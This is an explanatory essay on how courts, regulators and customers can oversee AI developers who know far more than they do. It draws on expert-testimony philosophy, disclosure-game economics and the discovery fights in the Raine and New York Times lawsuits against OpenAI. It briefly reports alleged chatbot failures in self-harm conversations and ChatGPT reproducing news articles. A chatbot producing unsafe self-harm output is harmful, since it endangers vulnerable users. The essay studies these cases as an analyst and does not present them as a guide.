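# Oversight of AI when the overseen party understands the system far better than the overseer

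## What does an overseer lack when the other side knows more?

Oversight of artificial intelligence means deciding whether claims about an AI system are true, and acting on the answer. Overseers usually know less about the system than the people they oversee. A court hearing a lawsuit, a regulator reviewing a product and a customer choosing a chatbot all depend on information from the company that built the system, and that company gains or loses from their decisions. Lawyers and philosophers worked on the same problem long before AI, mostly in connection with expert witnesses. The overseer, or judge, must decide whether a claim is true, and can be a person, a public body or, in some experiments, another AI model. The informed party is the developer, expert or AI system that knows more and has a stake in the decision.

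Suppose a developer says its tests showed that a chatbot was safe before release, but a user injured by the chatbot says the tests didn't show that. A judge must decide whether the company is liable, a regulator whether to act against the product, and a customer whether to let a child use it, though none of them ran the tests.

A similar dispute is before the courts. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his family sued its maker, OpenAI. The family alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought forward the 2024 launch of the model GPT-4o to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg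 Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, chiefly over safety claims they call unfounded. Florida had already sued, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The families' cases in San Francisco were still open on 1 December 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

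### Two different gaps

An overseer may face an access gap, which means it cannot see the relevant facts, such as conversation logs, code or internal tests. It may also face an understanding gap, where it can see the facts but cannot tell what they show. Disclosure addresses only the access gap, but people often confuse the two and expect it to close both.

The Raine case shows why full access to the transcripts may not be enough. According to The Decoder, OpenAI complained that the family had quoted only selected chats, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the court can read them but the public cannot. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that such cases involve private information and call for sensitivity. OpenAI counts more than 100 referrals to help. The family, in its *First Amended Complaint*, counts 1,275 mentions of suicide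 in ChatGPT's messages against 213 in Raine's, and 377 messages that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged for self-harm. All these counts could be correct, and a message urging Raine to call a suicide hotline might even appear in both sides' tallies, so a judge who reads every page will still not know which count matters.

The argument over testing is similar. The family cites results OpenAI published in August 2025, in which GPT-4o scored 100 percent on an older self-harm test but 73.5 percent on a newer one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a technical report on two models that anyone can download, gives the same 73.5 percent figure, along with figures for other models. Each number below is the share of outputs that passed.

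| Model | Older test, self-harm | Newer test, self-harm intent | Newer test, self-harm instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.849 | 0.735 |
| o4-mini | 1.000 | 0.862 | 0.901 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.984 | 0.893 | 0.899 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.995 | 0.950 | 0.910 |

There is no access gap for these figures, since anyone can read them, but a layperson could still misinterpret them. The family calls 73.5 percent a success rate for "identifying" self-harm instructions, but OpenAI's metric measures whether the model avoided producing unsafe output, as graded by other language models. The newer test uses long conversations, as real users do, but OpenAI also built it to be harder, so conversation length may explain only part of the drop. The score also doesn't mean that one in four real conversations on the subject goes wrong. OpenAI published the scores about fifteen months after GPT-4o's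 launch, so they don't establish which tests the company ran before launch. The family says only that the published material "suggests" isolated, single-prompt testing.

An outside engineer might understand all of this immediately but have no idea what OpenAI's pre-release logs contain, for lack of access. After enough compelled disclosure, the judge could have access without understanding. A parent choosing an app probably lacks both and has little more to go on than the company's assurances and an age rating.

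### Misleading with true statements

An informed party can exploit either gap without lying. von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief on AI regulation, uses the term "information capture" for two such methods: sharing only selected evidence and overwhelming the regulator with complex material. Selective disclosure works because each document is genuine and the overseer cannot see what is missing. Sheer volume works even when the overseer has received everything and the access gap has formally closed, because a small staff will not reach the decisive test log before the deadline.

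The choice of metric is a subtler problem. On the older test, GPT-4o tied for the best self-harm score of the four models, but on the newer one it came last in both self-harm categories. OpenAI says that its recent models "saturate" the older test, meaning they score so close to the maximum that the test no longer measures progress. OpenAI published both sets of results, but a company could publish only the older set without saying anything false, and its customers would learn almost nothing about which model to trust with a teenager.

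Technical vocabulary is a familiar obstacle for overseers, but replacing it with plain language only partly helps. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman distinguishes statements that a layperson cannot understand from those a layperson understands but cannot assess. For example, a customer can understand the claim "Our model passed every self-harm test" but cannot tell whether it is true or whether the tests were any good.

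### The novice and the two experts

Goldman's paper is about such a customer's position once somebody disagrees with the company. A novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other and must decide which to believe, without the time or ability to become an expert first. Scientists can assess one another by comparing the other's claims with their own knowledge, but the novice has no opinions in the field solid enough for that comparison.

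Goldman thinks the philosopher John Hardwig went too far in concluding that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. A novice may lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion but still have reasons to think one expert has better grounds than another. Goldman lists five possible sources of such reasons.

A novice can start with the experts' own arguments. Novices can seldom judge the premises, or how strongly they support the conclusion, but they can watch how the exchange goes. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, that is some evidence of who knows more. But fluency produces the same impression. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are, and people with this skill are paid well in litigation.

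A novice can also count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman shows with a little probability theory when the count is worthless. Let H be the disputed claim, X the event that a first expert believes it, and Y the event that a second expert does. The weight of both opinions together is

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

The first fraction is the weight of the first expert's opinion alone. The second is what the other expert adds, and it exceeds 1 only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose the first expert believes H with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. A novice who began at even odds should move to 67 percent. If the second expert agrees with the first 90 percent of the time whether or not H is true, the second fraction is 0.9/0.9 and the novice should stay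 at 67 percent. The same holds for a hundred such followers. If the second expert would instead agree only 45 percent of the time when H is false, the fraction is 0.9/0.45, or 2, and the novice should move to 80 percent. The weight of the second expert's agreement therefore depends on how independently the experts reached their views, which a novice rarely knows.

Credentials and ratings by other experts have a related weakness. A degree or licence shows that established members of a field judged the holder competent by the field's own standards, so if those standards are poor, it is weak evidence of expertise. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, where Dawes found plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

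Interests and biases are easier for an outsider to discover, and they matter. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. Evidence of bias helps most when only one side has something to gain, unlike in a lawsuit, where both do. A bias shared by a whole field is even harder to deal with, because the other experts a novice might consult share it too.

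Goldman thinks an expert's track record is perhaps the best of the five kinds of evidence. A novice who can't predict a solar eclipse can still see whether one happens on the predicted day, and a forecaster who keeps being right must know something. In practice, though, jurors can't investigate how often each witness has been right before, and for many experts nobody has kept a record.

Goldman himself calls the result "decidedly mixed", and I think even that is generous for the hardest cases.

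Using any of the five well takes some expertise, for example to judge whether a rebuttal answers the point or whether two laboratories worked independently.

Courts have long faced this difficulty. In 1901 Learned Hand, later a well-known American federal judge, complained in the *Harvard Law Review* that juries must choose between two expert statements, each based on experience foreign to their own. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* quotes the description of jurors as "incompetent for such a task", which is why the law calls experts at all. Yet when the experts disagree, the jurors must decide. Saks (2023) extends the objection to judges, who must separate sound testimony from unsound for the jury with no more training in the subject. Saks calls relying on the witnesses' "credibility" instead more an illusion than a solution. A court can appoint its own neutral expert,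 but it must then decide how far to trust that expert.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Hand's objection isn't fatal, because judging a claim often takes much less knowledge than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a fair amount of trial and error by hand, but checking that 83 and 97 do takes one multiplication. In one of Goldman's examples, someone who could never have diagnosed a broken air conditioner can watch the repair and feel whether the room gets cold. Luck is an unlikely explanation for success when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one effective medicine out of tens of thousands.

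A claim is verifiable if the overseer can check it with reasonable effort once somebody points out the evidence. The Raine complaint, for example, cites a pair of self-harm scores from OpenAI's technical reports. Few judges would have searched the reports for those scores, but once the family's lawyers cite them, a judge can confirm in a minute that the figures are there. A claim about what the figures imply about testing before launch would take much more work to check.

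Claims of failure tend to be easier to check than claims of safety. A single transcript can establish that a safeguard failed, but not that it works, because a safeguard has to work in every conversation the system might have. Outcomes eventually test a claim of safety, but for a chatbot that evidence arrives after release, when people may already have been hurt.

Every mechanism for helping a weak judge relies on checking being easier than searching. The judge's time and knowledge are more or less fixed, so somebody else has to do the searching and leave the judge a smaller question. Opposing lawyers do this when they look for flaws in a witness's method. The two sides do the same in debate, a protocol in which two informed parties argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. With an auditor or a neutral expert, the judge may check the person's independence and record instead of the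 technical claim. If the judge can check none of these things, the judge can only defer.

### What counts as an improvement

A judge who hears a confident expert may change their mind, feel surer and report that the testimony was helpful, all without getting closer to the truth. An oversight mechanism should therefore be evaluated by how much it improves the judge's accuracy over what the same judge would achieve unaided, not by its influence or by the judge's confidence or satisfaction. Accuracy is measured against ground truth, the correct answer as established independently of the judge. If a judge gets 60 of 100 disputes right alone and 70 with help, the mechanism has raised accuracy by ten percentage points.

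If that judge simply adopts whatever the informed party says, the judge's accuracy equals the share of disputes in which the informed party argues for the truth. If that share is 90 percent, deference raises the judge's accuracy from 60 percent to 90. If it is 50 percent, accuracy falls to 50, and the judge may well feel more certain than before. Researchers can distinguish a discerning judge from a credulous one only if their experiment includes cases in which the informed party is wrong.

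Experimenters can run this test because they choose questions whose answers they already know, but courts and regulators mostly can't. A verdict in the Raine case will settle who pays, but there will be no known correct answer to check it against. Evidence from real institutions is therefore less direct, and often comes from errors discovered years later.

Overall accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. If 90 of 100 products are safe, an overseer who approves all 100 is right 90 times but catches none of the 10 dangerous ones.

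## When do self-interested parties reveal the truth to an uninformed judge?

A company may publish a test result it would rather hide if it expects people to assume the worst when it stays silent. Since the early 1980s, economists have used models called disclosure games to study when this expectation leads to disclosure. In these models the informed party can withhold evidence but can't forge it, so everything the judge sees is true. This assumption lets economists study selective disclosure separately from lying. Real evidence doesn't fit it perfectly, though chat logs and audited accounts come fairly close.

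### Unravelling

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom found conditions under which the informed party discloses everything. Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. The developer knows the number and can either prove it to the judge or say nothing. The judge wants to estimate the number accurately, and the developer wants the estimate to be high.

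A naive judge assumes that a developer who discloses nothing has average quality, 5.5. Developers with a quality of 6 or more then disclose, because proof raises their rating, and developers with 1 to 5 keep quiet. The judge rates those five at 5.5 when their true average is 3, and so overrates them by 2.5 on average.

A judge who notices which developers stay silent will lower the estimate to 3. But then a developer with a 4 or a 5 does better by disclosing, which lowers the silent group's average further. In the table, each row's true average becomes the judge's estimate in the next row.

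| Judge's estimate after silence | Developers who stay silent | Their true average |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

Economists call this process unravelling. It stops when the judge can infer that any silent developer has a quality of 1, at which point the judge knows every developer's quality without investigating. Even a little suspicion removes most of the judge's error. Moving from the first row to the second cuts the average error across all ten qualities from 1.25 to 0.3.

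To hold a missing result against a developer, the judge needs no technical knowledge, but must know that the result exists, that the developer has it, and which way the developer wants to push the judge's estimate. These conditions often don't hold for AI systems. For example, a customer who had never heard of OpenAI's newer self-harm test could not have held a missing score against the company.

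Developers can also plead ignorance. Ronald Dye in 1985 and Steven Shavell in 1989 studied disclosure when the judge can't tell whether a silent party has any evidence. Suppose ten developers never tested their products and ten others did, with one result at each quality from 1 to 10. The untested products average 5.5 in quality, but their developers can't prove anything. A judge who reasons perfectly should rate silence at about 4.6, because the silent group consists of the ten untested developers and the four who hide results of 1 to 4. The judge overrates those four by about 2.1 on average and underrates the untested ones by about 0.9.

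The judge can't remove this error by reasoning better, because the judge's inference is already the best available. More testing would shrink the error. If nine in ten developers had results, the right estimate after silence would be about 2.9, and only developers with a 1 or a 2 would gain by hiding their result. A rule that required every developer to run the test would therefore restore unravelling, even without requiring anyone to publish the results, provided the judge knew about the test.

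### Adding an opponent

The outcome of the example changes if there is also an opponent who wants a low estimate, knows the quality and can prove it. With a naive judge, the developer proves any quality above 5.5 and the opponent proves any quality below it. The judge therefore learns the truth in all ten cases without suspecting either party.

An opponent who doesn't know the quality can't do this. They can only point out the silence and argue that it is a bad sign. That doesn't help the judge unless the judge hadn't already thought of it.

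*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines more generally when a judge needs competition between informed parties. If the judge reasons strategically and knows which facts are relevant and what the parties want, competition may be unnecessary, because unravelling leads even a single informed party to reveal the truth. If the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition isn't generally enough.

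Competition between developers could fail to reveal the truth to a regulator. Suppose two rivals rely on the same safety test and both know it is weak. Because they compete for customers, each will expose the other's failures on the test, but neither gains by telling the regulator that the test misses most of the danger. A regulator who doesn't suspect the problem could listen to both and never learn of it.

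Milgrom and Roberts found two situations in which competition can reduce or even eliminate the judge's need for knowledge and sophistication. In the first, the parties' interests are opposed enough that at least one party would prefer the correct decision to any mistaken one, and that party has both a reason to speak and the evidence to prove its point. In the second, the judge is trying to advance the parties' welfare, so a mistake again gives at least one of them a reason to object. Outside these situations, the judge needs both competition and sophisticated scepticism.

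A lawsuit between a user and a developer meets the condition on interests about as well as any dispute could, since one side's gain is the other's loss. But it usually fails the condition on information. An unsophisticated judge needs the developer's opponent to have the evidence, and the user typically has evidence only of their own side of what happened.

### Should the judge investigate instead?

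Instead of relying on a poorly informed opponent, the judge could investigate alone. Lawyers call a procedure inquisitorial when the judge gathers the evidence, as in much of continental Europe, and adversarial when the parties do, as in American and English trials. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* compares the two in a model where the parties report selectively. In that model, the adversarial procedure is strictly better even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties, because improving an interested party's information brings increasing returns, while improving the arbitrator's own doesn't.

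A simplified case shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose a disputed fact favours the developer half the time and the user the other half. The developer can prove a favourable fact 90 percent of the time, and the user can do so 30 percent of the time. A judge who investigates alone finds the truth 60 percent of the time, the average of those two rates, and guesses otherwise, and is therefore right in 80 percent of cases.

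Now the parties can present their evidence. If neither proves anything, the judge should find for the user, because a developer with a good case would nearly always have proved it. The judge then errs only when the developer had a good case but couldn't prove it, which happens 5 percent of the time. Accuracy rises to 95 percent, even though the two parties together know no more than the judge did.

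All of that gain comes from the judge drawing the right conclusion when neither side proves anything. If the judge flips a coin in those cases, accuracy stays at 80 percent, and if the judge rules against the user, it falls to 65 percent, which is worse than without the parties.

This last case is a problem for anyone suing an AI company. In an ordinary civil lawsuit the plaintiff bears the burden of proof, so the plaintiff loses if neither side proves anything. Discovery, in which a court can compel each side to hand over evidence, partly makes up for this by letting the plaintiff obtain evidence the company would have withheld.

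### Who looks for the evidence?

The parties in Shin's model have their information from the start, but in practice evidence costs money to find. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole studied who will make the effort to look for it. They assumed that a decision-maker can't observe how hard an investigator works and can tie the investigator's pay only to the decision that follows.

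Suppose a regulator can tighten a safety rule, loosen it or leave it alone. The regulator leaves it alone if there is no evidence, or if strong evidence on both sides cancels out. Searching for evidence on either side costs $1,000 and succeeds 40 percent of the time. A single investigator must decide in advance which searches to make, and earns a bonus whenever the rule changes.

After paying for one search, the investigator has little reason to pay for the second. The second search earns the bonus if it succeeds after the first has failed, a 24 percent chance, but loses the bonus if both succeed, a 16 percent chance. It therefore raises the chance of a bonus by only 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $12,500 to justify a $1,000 search. Since exactly one search succeeds 48 percent of the time, the regulator expects to pay $6,000 for work that costs $2,000.

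Two advocates are much cheaper. Each searches on one side and earns a bonus only if the rule moves in that direction, which happens 24 percent of the time for each advocate if both search. A bonus of about $4,167 covers an advocate's search cost on average, and the regulator expects to pay $2,000 in total. If searches succeeded half the time or more, no such bonus could get a single investigator to search both sides, because the second search would lose the investigator at least as many bonuses as it won. Paying the investigator when the rule stays the same doesn't help, since it rewards not searching.

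This is a good argument for partisanship, but it assumes that each side can search for evidence. Much of the evidence about a chatbot is on the developer's servers, and an outside advocate can't find it without some right of access, however large the bonus. An advocate also has a strong incentive to hide any evidence it finds that helps the other side.

Advocates' selection of favourable evidence affects what the judge sees even when both sides work hard. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, modelled an adversarial judge who relies on the difference between each side's most favourable pieces of evidence, and an idealised inquisitorial judge who averages a neutral sample. They found that neither regime dominates, because the parties have better information but the inquisitor is neutral.

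A judge can learn a lot from each side's most favorable evidence if both sides search equally hard. Suppose safety test results are spread evenly between 0 and 100, so the true average is 50. If each side runs nine tests and shows only the one that best supports its case, the developer's result will be about 90 and the opponent's about 10. A judge who averages the two gets 50. But if the developer runs 99 tests and the opponent can run only one, they will show results of 99 and 50 on average, and the judge's estimate will average 74.5. The judge is misled even though every result is genuine and both sides were heard. A judge who knew how many tests each side had run could correct for the imbalance, so learning that number may help more than seeing another test result.

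The judge also has to interpret the evidence, and the gap in understanding makes this harder. *Adversarial Decision Making* (2016) examines parties who offer competing interpretations of evidence to a court that can't perfectly tell which is more likely. In the article, each party faces a trade-off because a more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but brings a larger gain if it does. The resulting decisions favour the party whose interpretation is more extreme and less likely. Unravelling doesn't prevent this, because the court already has the evidence.

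### What cross-examination adds

An opponent with no evidence can still ask questions. Fluet and Lanzi (2026) modeled this in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* and found that the questioning can make decisions worse.

In their numerical example, the plaintiff's claim is true half the time, and the plaintiff must prove it. One piece of weak evidence always exists, and it points the right way 70 percent of the time. In half of cases, a decisive second piece also exists. Each side chooses how much to spend on searching, and a side whose search succeeds finds all the existing evidence. If the plaintiff shows only the weak piece and the defendant shows nothing, the judge can't tell whether the plaintiff is hiding a decisive piece or none exists.

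The defendant's lawyer then questions the plaintiff to suggest that something is missing. The questioning is informative but imperfect, so honest plaintiffs sometimes fail it. On redirect examination, the plaintiff's lawyer can ask follow-up questions to restore the plaintiff's credibility. The table gives the outcomes for one type of questioning.

| | No examination | Cross-examination only | Cross-examination and redirect |
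|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's search succeeds | 85.6% | 79.4% | 84.4% |
| Defendant's search succeeds | 50.3% | 30.8% | 41.2% |
| Honest plaintiff fails questioning | – | 44.0% | 4.8% |
| Dishonest plaintiff fails questioning | – | 84.9% | 54.5% |
| Judge decides correctly | 76.8% | 73.7% | 77.4% |

Cross-examination on its own catches most dishonest plaintiffs but still lowers accuracy. The defendant's lawyer wants the plaintiff to fail as often as possible, so the lawyer chooses questions that an honest plaintiff will often fail too. The lawyer can keep raising the honest plaintiff's chance of failing until a failure leaves the judge exactly undecided about the claim. The questioning then does nothing to improve the judge's decision. If both sides searched as hard as before, the total number of errors would stay the same, but some wrongful wins for the plaintiff would become wrongful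 wins for the defendant.

But both sides search less hard for evidence. Questioning the plaintiff's evidence takes the defendant less effort than finding their own, and the plaintiff has less to gain from evidence that may not survive the questioning, so the judge ends up with less information.

Redirect repairs much of this, because the defendant's lawyer no longer benefits from questions whose effect a sensible follow-up would undo. In the model, the examination then reveals as much as if the judge had asked the questions impartially with the same tools. But accuracy is only 0.6 percentage points higher than without examination, and even that gain isn't guaranteed. With a second type of questioning, in which answers more readily suggest concealment, accuracy is 71.7 percent with cross-examination alone and 76.0 percent with redirect, both below the 76.8 percent without examination. A judge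 with direct access to all the evidence would be right 85 percent of the time.

These figures depend on values that Fluet and Lanzi chose for illustration, so they are weak evidence of how often real courts err. The model also assumes, generously, that the judge reasons perfectly about probabilities. It is more useful for showing that an opponent who can cast doubt with little effort may stop looking for facts.

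### Do people reason this way?

Most of these models assume that the judge draws the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this assumption in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), using a laboratory game similar to the 1-to-10 example. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could disclose it or stay silent, but couldn't lie. A receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a more accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one.

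Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. If unravelling had worked, receivers would have learned nearly every number. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough when a number was withheld, and senders anticipated this. How much senders withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers didn't get repeated feedback. A receiver who learns the true number after every round can discover that silence usually means a low number, but a judge rarely finds out what a silent company was hiding.

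Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker, Olga Vyborna and Libor Dusek compared an adversarial procedure with an inquisitorial one in an experiment published in 2000. Two parties disputed a stake before a referee, and one of them, called Mr. Wrong, deserved to lose. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled all the evidence and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the outcome.

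Which procedure worked better depended on what the other party, Mr. Right, knew. When only Mr. Wrong had the discrediting information, the inquisitorial procedure revealed more of it and led to more accurate decisions. When Mr. Right had a clue to what Mr. Wrong was hiding, the adversarial procedure did better on both counts. The experimenters changed only the information, so this reversal is good evidence that the opponent's knowledge matters. It's weaker evidence about actual courts, where both sides have professional lawyers and recognising the hidden fact may take a specialist.

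Shin's argument matters most when the decisive fact never comes out, because the judge then has only silence to reason from. Block and Parker (2000) studied such cases in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*. Their decision-makers didn't make the inferences that Shin's model requires. Adversarial decision-makers were also more likely than inquisitorial ones to divide the stake equally. In the version published in 2004, they reported that inquisitorial decisions were more accurate when the fact stayed hidden.

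Splitting the stake equally between two parties who tell conflicting stories gives half to someone who deserves none of it, though it may feel fair to the judge. It also rewards concealment, because a party who would lose everything if the truth came out can get half just by keeping the judge uncertain.

### What the opponent has to know

In the simplest version of the theory, the opponent knows the disputed fact and can prove it. Few people who challenge an AI developer are in that position. Block and his colleagues' experiment suggests a requirement that is easier to meet, since Mr. Right had only a clue and that was enough to reverse the result.

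A clue helps because it lets the opponent ask a specific question. A company can ignore a general complaint that it must be hiding something, and an unsophisticated judge may let it. But if the opponent asks for the results of a named test on long conversations, run in a particular month, a refusal looks suspicious even to a judge who has never thought about how parties choose what to disclose. The opponent still needs a way to compel an answer and someone who can interpret the data.

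Such experts are expensive, and the developer can usually afford more of them. In *Expert Asymmetry*, Granato, Callister and Pang (2026) find that defendants in securities litigation have an advantage in experts. They argue that this advantage is probably unavoidable in class actions under an adversarial system, and that it is a reason for courts to appoint more experts of their own.

Scepticism takes fewer resources than an informed opponent, and it is very effective in the 1-to-10 example. With a naive judge, an opponent who knows the quality in 30 percent of cases cuts the average overrating of the five worst products from 2.5 to 1.75. A judge who rates a silent developer's product at 3 instead of 5.5 cuts it to 0.6 without an opponent. An opponent facing a naive judge would need to know the quality in 76 percent of cases to do as well. But this comparison assumes that every developer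 has a result to disclose. If some never ran the test, a sceptical judge marks them down along with those who ran it and hid a bad score. Telling the two groups apart takes an opponent with some information or a judge with the power to investigate.

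## What can a court make an AI developer hand over, and who can make sense of it?

An AI developer's opponent in an American federal lawsuit can try to get the developer's information through discovery, which takes place mostly before trial. Each side can demand documents and data, send the other written questions, and question witnesses under oath in depositions. A company may also have to choose someone to testify on its behalf and prepare that person to answer. A plaintiff might ask the developer for chat logs, safety tests, training data and internal messages about a launch.

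Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a request must concern a claim or defence in the case and be proportionate. To decide whether it is proportionate, judges must weigh the cost against the likely benefit and consider the amount at stake, each side's resources and the parties' "relative access" to the information. The last factor favours a plaintiff whose evidence is on the defendant's servers.

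A developer can rarely withhold material solely because it is secret, since the judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees it and how they use it. Under the strictest common terms, "attorneys' eyes only", a party's outside lawyers and approved experts may read a document but the party itself may not. This stops a competitor from learning trade secrets through a lawsuit. It also widens the gap in understanding between the developer and the other side, whose lawyers can't show the document to their client's own engineers.

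Some material never leaves the developer's control. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other publishers brought similar cases. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a tightly controlled set-up in one room in San Francisco where the publishers could search the data on laptops OpenAI supplied. The publishers later filed a motion for sanctions, complaining of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and of software that OpenAI refused to install (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

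In November 2024 the publishers reported that OpenAI engineers had erased the publishers' programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI's account, in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, is that the Times requested a configuration change that wiped a temporary drive, and only had to run its searches again. In both accounts, the publishers' inspection of OpenAI depended on OpenAI itself.

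### Twenty million conversations

The biggest discovery dispute in the case concerns ChatGPT's logs. The publishers allege that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, which both sides call regurgitation. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission, depending partly on whether it harms the market for the original. The logs record ChatGPT's answers to users, so they are relevant to both the allegation and the defence.

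In July 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI hand over a sample of 120 million of its tens of billions of logs. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more. In October, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider, OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. The next day the publishers asked for the whole sample, and on 7 November Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the case, ordered OpenAI to produce it.

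In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI objected that the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99 percent of the conversations were irrelevant to their claims. It also argued, in a letter to Wang quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that courts don't let people who sue Google dig through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a pretext. Wang declined to reconsider in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026.

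Stein found that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The sample was a small part of the total, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a protective order already limited use of the data. Stein also rejected the argument that a court must choose the least burdensome form of discovery. Even logs without any of the publishers' text were relevant, because they bear on fair use. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains that they could show whether ChatGPT's ordinary answers compete with the publishers' articles.

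OpenAI's privacy argument still has some merit, because the users weren't parties to the lawsuit and a conversation about someone's illness or divorce can identify them even without a name. But only the Times' lawyers and expert analysts were to see the data, and lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* thought there was almost no risk that those people would try to identify anyone.

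### Who runs the search

If OpenAI had run the search, the publishers would have seen only what it found. A search for a newspaper's name misses an article that ChatGPT reproduced without credit, and a search for exact sentences misses a close paraphrase. A developer can choose its search terms honestly and still leave out much of what the other side needs.

Suppose the sample contains 40 copied passages and the developer's search finds 24. An opponent who receives only those 24 can't tell whether the true number is 24 or 400. With the whole sample, the opponent can run a different search. Say it finds 20 passages, including 12 of the developer's 24. The second search found half of the developer's passages, so it probably found about half of all the copied passages, which puts the total at about 40. This works only if the two searches miss passages independently. If both look for exact matches,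 both will miss the same paraphrases and the estimate will be too low.

When the publishers' experts searched the logs, they largely confirmed OpenAI's figure. According to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its own expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or 0.00012 percent. The memorandum reports a rate of 0.00011 percent from the Times and Daily News experts and lower rates from the other publishers. OpenAI had fought to be the only party searching the logs, but its figure is more credible because its opponents could check it.

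The number still needs interpretation. At the same rate, 20 billion conversations would contain 24,000 reproductions, so a publisher can call the problem large while OpenAI calls it vanishingly rare. The longest verbatim passages were only 29 and 43 words long, but counting verbatim text misses close summaries, which the publishers also complain about.

Experts for several publishers also tried to force the models to reproduce articles. OpenAI reports that they used more than 250 million prompts, including on models it never released, and extracted parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works, getting less than 4.4 percent of the text of those works on average. OpenAI objects that no ordinary user would go to such lengths. That objection is good if the question is what readers received from ChatGPT, but weaker if it is what the models had memorised. A judge may need an expert to see that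 the two kinds of study measure different things.

### What the publishers learned in 2026

The publishers won the order but didn't immediately get usable data. OpenAI first delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the period for gathering facts ended.

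In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal and another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In April an OpenAI representative, Vincent Monaco, testified again because Wang had found the first deposition inadequate. According to the News Plaintiffs, Monaco admitted that OpenAI could search its logs and had compiled more than 80 million conversations with identifying details already removed, 78 million of them by June 2023, before the Times sued. Yet in May 2025 Monaco had told the court in a sworn statement that OpenAI's infrastructure had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content.

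The public version of the motion blacks out much of this testimony, so outsiders have to rely on the publishers' summary. If the summary is right, the court spent months designing a sample partly because it believed a false statement about what OpenAI could do. Detecting this required a witness to answer specific questions under oath, and neither Wang nor the publishers could have done it by reading more chat logs.

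In May 2026 OpenAI said that the 78 million conversations had been available on one of the inspection machines since April 2025. The publishers had been demanding that dataset without realising it was there. They formally had access, but nobody had told them which files mattered.

In a motion filed in July, the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations and to treat substantial regurgitation as proven. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations, some of them after a May 2025 order to preserve them. They also say that OpenAI had deleted over a million of the conversations chosen for the sample and replaced them, and that it replaced another 731,402 after a processing error. OpenAI replied that the publishers want to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion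 seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

The replacements alone probably matter less than the publishers imply. Suppose OpenAI replaced two million of the 20 million conversations, and the originals had contained reproductions ten times as often as the rest. The original sample would then have contained about 46 reproductions instead of 24, which is still a tiny rate. The earlier deletions are harder to assess, because the surviving logs can't show what was in the missing ones, and people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall may have been more likely to delete their chats.

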